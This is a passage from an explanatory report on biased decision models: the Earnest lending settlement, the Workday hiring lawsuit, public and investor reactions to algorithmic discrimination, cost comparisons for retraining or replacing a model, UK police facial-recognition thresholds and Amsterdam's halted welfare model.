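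One input to the model was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different results because their colleges had different default rates. The state alleged that for one product this input made Earnest more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Upstart had faced a similar complaint about its use of colleges.

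The state also objected to practices outside the model. Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, under what the state called a "Knockout Rule". Its underwriters could override the model without written policies, as National Law Review reported, and its refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. Therefore, nobody can say how much of the $2.5 million was for the model's disparities. The settlement resolved the allegations without a court ruling.

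Besides making the payment, Earnest had to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, test its lending for fairness every year, set up a governance structure for AI, and report regularly to the state. If an input predicted defaults well, losing it can cost a lender more than a fine. When lawyers estimate the cost of a claim, they should include the possible cost of rebuilding the model.

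Some lenders avoid testing for legal reasons, but a lender can also be accused of failing to test, as Earnest was. The case also shows that legal exposure now depends heavily on where customers live. Federal agencies were already withdrawing from disparate impact cases when Massachusetts announced the settlement, and National Law Review described the state as one of the first to impose both a payment and extensive changes over such claims.

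The $2.5 million settlement is a poor measure of the harm. Earnest agreed to pay it to the state, and the announcement gives no estimate of how many applicants lost a loan or paid too much. Enforcement can also be slow. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014, eleven years before the settlement.

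### When the model comes from a supplier

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that a job applicant filed in California in 2023, is testing how much of the legal risk falls on the supplier when an organisation buys a model. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. The plaintiffs claim that its AI features screened out applicants because of race, sex, age or disability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning that it did part of their hiring for them.

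The judge has since widened part of the case, ruling in June 2026 that California's discrimination law can apply even when Workday screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere, because the company allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim about stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

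Workday calls the claims false, and says its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". DWP gave a similar assurance, and in both cases leaving a trait out of the inputs does not rule out a disparity in the results. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, which is a more relevant defence if the tests are good.

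The dispute is now about how many people can sue together. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and reject the broader classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

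Legal exposure depends heavily on how many people a lawsuit covers. At an invented cost of $1,000 per person, 15,000 people would cost Workday $15 million, and 2 million people would cost it $2 billion. Workday describes the proposed classes as covering "millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. A single expected value is not a useful summary of a company's exposure in this position, because one procedural ruling could change the figure a hundredfold.

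Workday makes three main arguments against a group claim:

- Its customers make the decisions. Each employer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject.
- There is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

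The plaintiffs' rejections are weaker evidence against the software than they seem. People who got the job have little reason to join the lawsuit, so the plaintiffs would mostly report rejection whether or not the software had any effect. A fair test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded, with and without the software's features. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert analysed neither age nor causation. Even if a disparity exists, the claim could fail because nobody can measure it.

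An employer that buys such software remains at risk whichever side wins. If Workday persuades the judge that each employer made its own decisions, future plaintiffs will have reason to sue the employers. If the plaintiffs win, Workday would be liable as the employers' agent, which would not normally excuse the employers. A buyer should therefore keep its own record of which features it switched on, how it configured them and what happened to applicants from each group.

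### Does concern for reputation protect customers?

Since lawsuits are rare and regulators have limited reach, companies and their defenders often appeal to reputation. On this view, no sensible company would deploy a harmful model, because its customers would leave. The argument needs four premises:

1. The harm becomes known outside the organisation.
2. People trace it to the model and to the organisation that uses it.
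3. The public reacts in proportion to the harm.
4. The organisation foresees this reaction and prevents the harm.

All four have to hold. If each held independently in 70% of cases, all four would hold in only about 24%. The argument can still work for a famous company with a visible product, but it is much weaker for a little-known lender or a welfare agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere.

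#### Who finds out?

Rejected applicants see only their own results, so few of them can spot a disparity. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers used AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation. Experts suggest this is partly because applicants often don't know when an employer uses AI.

In the best-known counterexample, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter in November 2019 that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his own household. These cases were unusual because married couples can easily compare their limits and know a lot about each other's finances, and both men had large audiences. Strangers refused by the same lender can't compare their treatment this way.

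New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card. In March 2021, after analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank had assessed each person separately, and spouses who share their money can have different credit histories. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

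Apple and Goldman Sachs were under suspicion for more than a year over a disparity that the regulator did not find unlawful. A lawful model can still damage a company's reputation, so an approver cannot rely on a legal opinion to cover that risk. Much of the damage might have been avoided if the bank had been able to answer the complaint promptly by explaining the two credit limits.

The opposite error, in which a real bias attracts no bad publicity, is probably more common, though hidden cases are hard to count. British police knew about a bias in their facial recognition software for over a year before it was published. The public learned about the disparities in Amsterdam's welfare model largely because the city shared its code and data with journalists, which few companies would do. Concern for reputation can even discourage disclosure, since keeping quiet about a disparity can also avoid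 bad publicity and is often cheaper than fixing it.

#### Who gets the blame?

People who learn of a harm may still be unable to tell what caused it. At Earnest, a model, a fixed rule and human overrides all affected applicants. In the Workday case, the parties disagree about whether the software scored most of the plaintiffs. The Apple Card carried one company's name, but another company made the credit decisions.

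An experiment in the Netherlands suggests that using a supplier can shift blame. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people about discrimination by a public body. Participants held the body no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. But they held it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed externally.

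The first result supports the argument from reputation, because a public body could not escape blame by attributing the decision to the machine. The second weakens the argument, because a body that bought its model risks less damage to its reputation, even though the person whose benefits stop suffers the same harm whoever wrote the code. The body may then test the model less carefully, despite usually knowing less about how it was built.

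In *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present evidence from share prices that one firm's ethical failures with AI can also hurt the firms that buy from it. A company that buys a model may therefore attract less blame for the model it uses but still lose value because of a supplier's failure elsewhere.

#### Is the outrage proportionate?

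The main evidence on public reactions comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. In eight studies, mostly online, participants read about a company whose hiring process discriminated against women. In most of the studies, some participants read that an algorithm had rated the applicants, while others read about the same discrimination by a human recruiter.

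The main comparisons, all on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Negative view of a company that discriminated | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Positive view of a company with unusually equal hiring | 41.9 | 50.8 |
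| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

Participants were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by a person's, apparently because they thought it less motivated by prejudice. Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain this. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference in outrage.

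Participants already disliked the company somewhat for using an algorithm to screen people. When the algorithm discriminated, their outrage rose by about 41 points, compared with 49 when a human recruiter did, and the final levels of outrage at the two companies did not differ significantly. A company that expects the public to forgive it because a machine made the decision could easily be wrong.

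The row about equal hiring shows that participants gave the company less credit for unusually equal results when an algorithm produced them than when a human did. An organisation that spends money on a fairer model may therefore improve its reputation less than it deserves, which further weakens the incentive to look for one.

Outrage at a biased algorithm also depended on who employed its programmers, even when the harm to applicants was the same. In one study, participants read that an algorithm had penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Their average outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.8 when told that the programmers worked for a company known for sexism, and 5.0 when told that they worked for a women-friendly one.

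The size of these effects is uncertain. In the study behind the first row, Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference among the first 240 people, then recruited more to reach a total of about 800. Adding participants after a non-significant result raises the chance of a false positive. But they registered the extension in advance, the final result was very strong, and five further studies found a difference in the same direction. The largest of these, with 1,503 people recruited to resemble the UK population, found a relatively small effect.

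The finding about liability is limited because all 225 participants were men and the question was about intentional discrimination. A disparate impact claim does not require intent, so a company should not infer from this finding that an algorithm gives it much protection against one.

A later paper, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reported the reverse. In its four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from rivalry between research groups. The answer probably depends on how researchers describe the algorithm and the people behind it, though neither set of studies settles this.

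None of Bigman and colleagues' eight studies varied how many people the discrimination affected or how badly, so they cannot show directly whether outrage grows with harm. Participants were also told that discrimination had occurred and what had caused it. In practice the public has to work that out, and it can react strongly before anyone has measured a disparity, as it did with the Apple Card.

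#### Do investors react?

Outrage protects customers only if it costs the company something. Researchers look for this cost in share prices by comparing a share's return on the day of bad news with the return they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. If the share falls by 3% instead, the abnormal return is −1.8%, which the researcher attributes to the news.

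*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, applied this method to ten large US technology companies and news about biased AI. It found no consistent, statistically significant fall in share prices. Chinchankar concludes that there is no evidence that shareholder pressure is enough to prevent biased AI.

That is a fair conclusion, but a study this small could miss a substantial cost. If it covers ten events and the share prices normally vary by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the average abnormal return would have to be about −0.9% to be statistically significant. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of $9 billion. A scandal that cost the company $1 billion would lower its share price by 0.1%, which is too little for the study to detect.

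Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal loss of 21% at five US financial firms after AI incidents. With only five firms, one very large loss can dominate the average. Losses of 5% at four firms and 85% at the fifth would produce the same figure. The study covers AI incidents generally, so it does not isolate the effect of bias. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, but this may be because firms already in trouble have more incidents.

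An approver cannot use either result to put a figure on reputational damage. Share prices are also unsuitable as a measure for many organisations in this field, because a welfare agency or police force has no shareholders and the people it deals with cannot go elsewhere.

#### What managers expect

The remaining premise is that organisations foresee the public's reaction. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested how stable managers' expectations are. They ran two online experiments, each with about 500 US adults who had management experience. Participants read two business cases, one about using AI in hiring and one about using it to approve loans, and learned that the algorithm produced a gender or racial imbalance. They then recommended whether to adopt it and estimated how likely and how damaging a lawsuit or bad publicity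 would be.

Between the two cases in the first experiment, a third of the managers read a published essay arguing that AI cannot be fully free of bias. Another third read one arguing that a biased algorithm can still be better than biased humans, and the rest read nothing. Neither essay contained any facts about the model in the case.

| Change compared with reading no essay, in standard deviations | Bias is unavoidable | Compare with humans |
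|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to adopt the AI | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Expected likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Expected damage if they happen | +0.06 | −0.14 |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile in willingness to adopt. But a single essay changed both the decision and the forecast of legal and reputational risk, which suggests that the forecasts had little basis. In the second experiment, adding mathematical notation and a physicist's credentials to an expert's opinion also shifted recommendations, by 0.21 standard deviations against the AI or 0.27 in favour. The notation only repeated what the text already said.

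The managers made hypothetical decisions with no money at stake, and fewer than half said they worked, or might work, in roles that involve such choices. Real approvers would have lawyers and more time, but they also read the news, and a recent scandal at another company could easily affect their estimates in the same way.

More worryingly, the fear led managers to favour the option with larger disparities. Cowgill and colleagues took the imbalances from earlier studies in which the algorithm had smaller disparities than the human process it would replace. Managers who read that bias is unavoidable became more likely to keep the human process. The effect remained when they imagined that engineers had spent six months improving the algorithm.

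Managers who were shown the existing process's disparities rated the AI more favourably and thought lawsuits less likely and less damaging. Other managers had to click a link to see those figures, and there is some evidence that those who had read the pessimistic essay were less interested in doing so. An approver should therefore see the existing process's disparities on the same page as the model's.

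Fear of publicity can lead an organisation to make a decision that is safer for itself but worse for its customers. Cowgill and colleagues note that human judgements are harder to audit, so returning to human review may reduce the risk of a lawsuit without reducing the disparity.

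## Retraining, changing supplier, restricting use or withdrawing

An organisation can respond to a biased model by going back to human review, restricting how its staff use the model, retraining it or buying a different one. These options take very different amounts of time. Police chiefs in the UK tightened their face-matching system within weeks of learning that it was biased, but the replacement will reach forces almost three years after the first warning. Someone has to decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

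### Should the model run while the work goes on?

Suppose a model would bring an organisation 200 a month, in thousands of pounds, and do harm worth 90 a month to the people it treats worse. Retraining would take three months and cost 150. It has a 60% chance of cutting the harm by two-thirds, to 30 a month, and otherwise changes nothing. The table shows the expected value of each choice over 12 months, counting the organisation's gains and other people's losses equally:

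| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy as is | 12 × 110 | 1,320 |
| Deploy now and retrain meanwhile | 3 × 110 + 0.6 × 9 × 170 + 0.4 × 9 × 110 − 150 | 1,494 |
| Wait for the retraining, then deploy | 0.6 × 9 × 170 + 0.4 × 9 × 110 − 150 | 1,164 |

The best choice is to deploy the model while retraining it, as the DWP did. Waiting to deploy it is the worst choice, because the organisation loses three months in which the model would do more good than harm.

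Now suppose the harm is 270 a month, so successful retraining would cut it to 90. If retraining fails, the organisation abandons the model. Deploying the model as is would lose 840 over the year. Waiting is now worth 0.6 × 9 × 110 − 150 = 444. Deploying while retraining is worth only 234, because the model's harm exceeds its benefit by 70 in each of the first three months.

Waiting for the retrained model and using the current one during retraining differ only in what happens during those three months. The organisation should keep the current model running only if its monthly benefit exceeds its monthly harm, which here means a harm below 200. The price of retraining and its chance of success affect whether retraining is worthwhile, but not whether to use the current model in the meantime. In the first version of the example, retraining is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 28%.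 At a 60% chance, it is worthwhile if it takes less than about eight months.

The example values a month without the model at zero, so both the benefit and the harm must be measured relative to the existing process. If the model does harm worth 270 a month and the existing process does harm worth 100, the model adds only 170. That is less than the benefit of 200, so running the model during retraining is again the better choice.

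An organisation that ignores harm to others would value the three choices in the table at 2,400, 2,250 and 1,650. It would never retrain, because its managers would see retraining only as a cost.

Retraining can also make things worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doubles the harm from 90 to 180 and nobody notices for the rest of the year. This lowers the value of deploying while retraining from 1,494 to 1,413, which removes nearly half of the gain from retraining. A budget for retraining should therefore include a new test for disparities that covers both the group the correction targeted and other groups.

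### Restricting use: the police match threshold

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect's face, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores how closely each photo resembles the picture and lists the best matches above a set threshold. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. Forces make about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

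A false match mainly endangers people in the database, who can become suspects in crimes they had nothing to do with. Tightening the match threshold protects them by shortening the list of possible matches, and it doesn't require a new model.

#### A change that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men. The department later commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) says the laboratory's draft findings of possible bias date from March 2024.

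Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024.

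The public did not hear about it until December 2025. In the meantime, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

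#### What the laboratory measured

The laboratory tested the algorithm, made by the company Cognitec, with photos of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). It searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained the volunteer's own photo, so the algorithm should have found it. In 3,914 searches, it did not, so any match above the threshold was false.

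National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives these results for two thresholds:

| Group | False matches at a threshold of 0.8 | True matches found at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The false match rate at 0.8 was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the average for Black people does not show the large difference between the sexes. Rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76. At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone.

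The higher threshold removed the disparity in false matches, but the algorithm still correctly matched Black people less often than white or Asian people. A missed match may help a Black suspect avoid detection. But police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a missed match hurts the person's family.

The rate for white people amounts to about one false match in the whole test. The rate for Black people is more than 100 times as high. One or two more false matches among white people would change that ratio greatly, but the gap itself is not in doubt.

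Rates in real searches are probably higher. The police database has about 105 times as many photos as the test database, so the algorithm has many more chances to find a lookalike. If every photo had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 1% in the test would mean a rate of about 65% in the police database. The volunteers' photos were also mostly clear, unlike many CCTV images.

#### The argument over the reversal

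The police had a serious case for going back to the lower threshold, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. According to the Home Office, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. At 0.9, it found the right person in only 91.9%, even with good photos. A match is also only a lead, and both the operator and the investigating officer are supposed to check it before anyone acts.

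The NPCC acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but said it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Home Office also leaves the threshold to the police. In another answer headed *Police*, Jones (2026) explained in March that a chief constable sets it for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

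The police and the Home Office have refused to say what the threshold is. It must be below 0.9 if the algorithm still finds over 99% of true matches.

Pete Fussey, who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He thought convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and pointed out that false matches also waste police time. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would cut the number needing a human check from about 14,000 to 3,500.

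The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak reassurance. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. Questioning an innocent person does some harm even if no arrest follows, but the arrest figures don't include these cases.

How much the police lost depends on which matches the higher threshold removed. If the threshold was close to 0.9 and worked as well on real searches as it did in the laboratory, the 14% of searches that still produced a match would include about 92% of all the true matches. That means at most about 15% of searches could have had a true match. The other 41 of every 100 searches would have produced only false leads under the lower threshold, and the police would have lost very little by raising it.

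But the right person can easily get a low score if the picture is blurred or taken from a bad angle. The higher threshold could therefore have removed many more true matches in practice than in the laboratory. Police could have found out by following up a random sample of the removed matches and counting how many were correct, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such count.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. This makes it hard to believe that a large share of the 56% were useful, although Scottish police may use the searches differently from other forces.

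The police could also have kept the higher threshold for ordinary cases and allowed the lower one only for murders, rapes and missing people, where losing a lead does the most harm. Or they could have required a second operator to examine any match scoring between the two thresholds, without knowing the first operator's conclusion. Either restriction would have kept some of the leads while exposing fewer people to false matches.

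#### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its report on November 11, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, the inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. It also found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did too little checking before they acted on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

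These findings weaken the police case, because the reversal relied on human checks to catch the extra false matches. They do not show how often the checks fail. A small number of bad cases among hundreds of thousands of searches could mean the checks usually work, or that few failures are discovered. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, said police were not logging their use of the system, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

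The inspectors also found that some users had run searches using blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which makes the results less reliable. Forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, so some people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, said police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

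CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, repeats the inspectorate's figures for the scale of use. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for somebody to check. That share is higher than the 56% before the threshold went up in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

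Essex Police were more cautious with a different tool, live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. The force found possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its use before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A pause protects people while the force investigates, and the force can resume later without buying or building anything.

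### Changing supplier: the replacement algorithm

The Home Office chose a new algorithm, made by Idemia, through an open competition in which it tested the bidders' products. The National Physical Laboratory then tested Idemia's algorithm with the same volunteers and kinds of photos as Cognitec's. Idemia's scores use a different scale, so its thresholds are in the thousands.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false matches, so there was no disparity between groups.

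Disparities appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches produced a false match overall, but the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers (90.2% of Black women).

The new algorithm is very likely an improvement. The laboratory ran roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the database, and none produced a false match. If the searches were independent, the true false-match rate under those conditions is unlikely to be above 0.5%, about a twentieth of the rate for Cognitec's algorithm at 0.8. But each woman appeared in about ten searches, so the searches were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger.

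However, a perfect score suggests the test was too easy to reveal the algorithm's weaknesses. Even the old algorithm, with no threshold, ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for different image quality, so the best range for clear photos may not suit CCTV. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but the test supports that claim only at certain thresholds and on mostly good photos.

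The police could also choose a threshold outside the range. A second Home Office document, also called *Summary* (2025), leaves the police to decide later changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that find the new system returns too few leads could therefore make the same argument as in 2024. Setting a maximum permitted disparity before the rollout would make it harder for the police to lower the threshold without first showing that the new setting was fair.

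The government has committed £26 million to the new national system. In December 2025 it expected the system to start operating in 2026. In March 2026 Jones said that police would test it over the coming months before any decision on a rollout. The Home Office announced on November 4, 2026 that forces could start introducing the new algorithm from 2027. By then, police will have run well over half a million searches with the old algorithm since the laboratory's first warning.

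The Home Office also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias in police technologies. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. No comprehensive law currently covers facial recognition, and the inspectors said this makes it harder for forces to know which safeguards they need.

### Depending on a supplier

An organisation that builds its own model can change the training data and retrain it, but a buyer usually cannot, because the supplier keeps the data and the code. The National Physical Laboratory could measure how often Cognitec's algorithm made false matches for each group, but such a test does not show whether the cause was the training photos, the way the software locates a face or something else. Without that information, a buyer can adjust the settings, ask the supplier for a better version or stop using the product.

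The police used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said that several upgrades had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", and that it had completely replaced the part that finds faces in a picture. If this is true, upgrading might have reduced the bias sooner than a new national system would. But Cognitec had a commercial interest in keeping its contract, and the Home Office would have had to test the upgrade before relying on it.

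#### Why each product needs its own test

Test results do not carry over from one product to another, or even from one setting to another. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports the laboratory's fairness tests of a third supplier's algorithm at three thresholds, using watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 people. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63. A force using a lower threshold or a much longer watchlist could not assume the same result.

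A leading product can still make far more errors for some groups than for others. CaraComp cites research finding that the top-performing face recognition system in March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. A buyer that switched to this system for its overall accuracy could end up with a larger disparity than before.

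Repeating a test is much cheaper if the organisation keeps the materials. The Metropolitan Police collected the volunteers' photos in 2022 to test an algorithm from NEC, and the laboratory reused them to test algorithms from Cognitec and Idemia, so it did not have to recruit 401 people again. Using the same photos also makes the suppliers' results easier to compare, but any weakness in the photos, such as a lack of blurred images, affects every comparison.

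A buyer also has to repeat the test when a supplier updates its model. The model may change before the test is finished, as happened when Upstart replaced its baseline model during the monitor's analysis.

#### What to settle in the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. An approver should therefore check that the contract gives the organisation:

- the right to test the model on its own cases and see every score, since a final list of matches does not show how the results would change at another threshold;
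- notice of updates, and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one;
- the right to leave without a penalty if a disparity exceeds an agreed limit;
- copies of its past inputs and results, so that it can compare a new supplier with the old one.

Without these rights, the cost of changing supplier can make a poor model look acceptable. The organisation may have to pay for the rest of the old contract, connect the new software to its records, retrain its staff and run both systems for a while.

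In the earlier example, the harm was worth 90 a month. Suppose changing supplier would cost 300, including ending the old contract and running new tests, and would take nine months, with the old model in use until then. The change would have an 80% chance of cutting the harm by two-thirds, or 60 a month. Over 12 months, only three would benefit from the change, so it would reduce the expected harm by 0.8 × 3 × 60 = 144. This is less than the change would cost, so the organisation would do better to keep the old model.

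Changing supplier becomes more worthwhile the longer the organisation plans to use the model. It pays for itself after about 15 months and beats retraining after about 40, if both improvements last. An approver who considers only the current budget year will almost always reject a change of supplier. Next year's approver will face the same calculation, so the organisation could keep a biased product for many years without ever deciding to.

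### Retraining, then withdrawing: Amsterdam

Amsterdam owned its welfare model, Smart Check, and could change it freely. The fullest account of what happened is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The city began designing the model in 2019. More than half of its investigations into welfare applications were finding no wrongdoing, and officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used a method that lets staff see how each input affects a person's score.

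#### The first bias and the correction

The team ran its first test in May 2022. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team measured its caseworkers the same way and found the opposite pattern, with Dutch people and women wrongly flagged more often.

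The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the model. They reweighted the training data by nationality, and in the next test the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model could judge better than staff which applications needed investigation.

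The Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and advocates who advised the city, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the team removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against a smaller group, such as women with a migration background. A team could correct that bias and still miss one against such women in certain postcodes.

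#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model while a caseworker also reviewed each one. The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer. According to the journalists, it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, as caseworkers did.

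The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts conflict on whether the model worked, which matters a great deal in judging whether stopping was right. In both, the city could not show that the model did not discriminate.

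The pilot was too small to show that. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The margin of error on this 4.4-point gap is about 4.1 points, so the true gap could be almost nothing or more than 8 points. Results for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, would be far less certain.

#### The decision to stop

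The team did not think the results were a reason to abandon the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. At the pace of the four-month pilot, that would have brought the total to about 6,400 applications. This would have halved the margin of error only if the model stayed the same, because each refined version would have needed a fresh set of results.

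In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found a pilot that showed enormous bias "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

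The city could not recover the money it had already spent, so that money was no reason to continue. The approver had to compare the cost of another year with the benefit of a working model. If the journalists are right about its performance, the case for stopping was strong even without the bias, because the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding errors. The predicted saving of €2.4 million a year had depended on the model flagging fewer people and finding errors better than caseworkers did.

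If the city's more favourable account is right, the choice was harder. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped because it could not meet "with certainty" the condition that the model must not discriminate. No test can provide certainty, and the caseworkers' process would have failed the same condition. Groot Wassink could reasonably have demanded stronger evidence for a new system than for an old one, because a false fraud alarm can delay a poor person's income. But requiring certainty effectively ruled out every model, and the city could have decided that in 2019 and saved the money.

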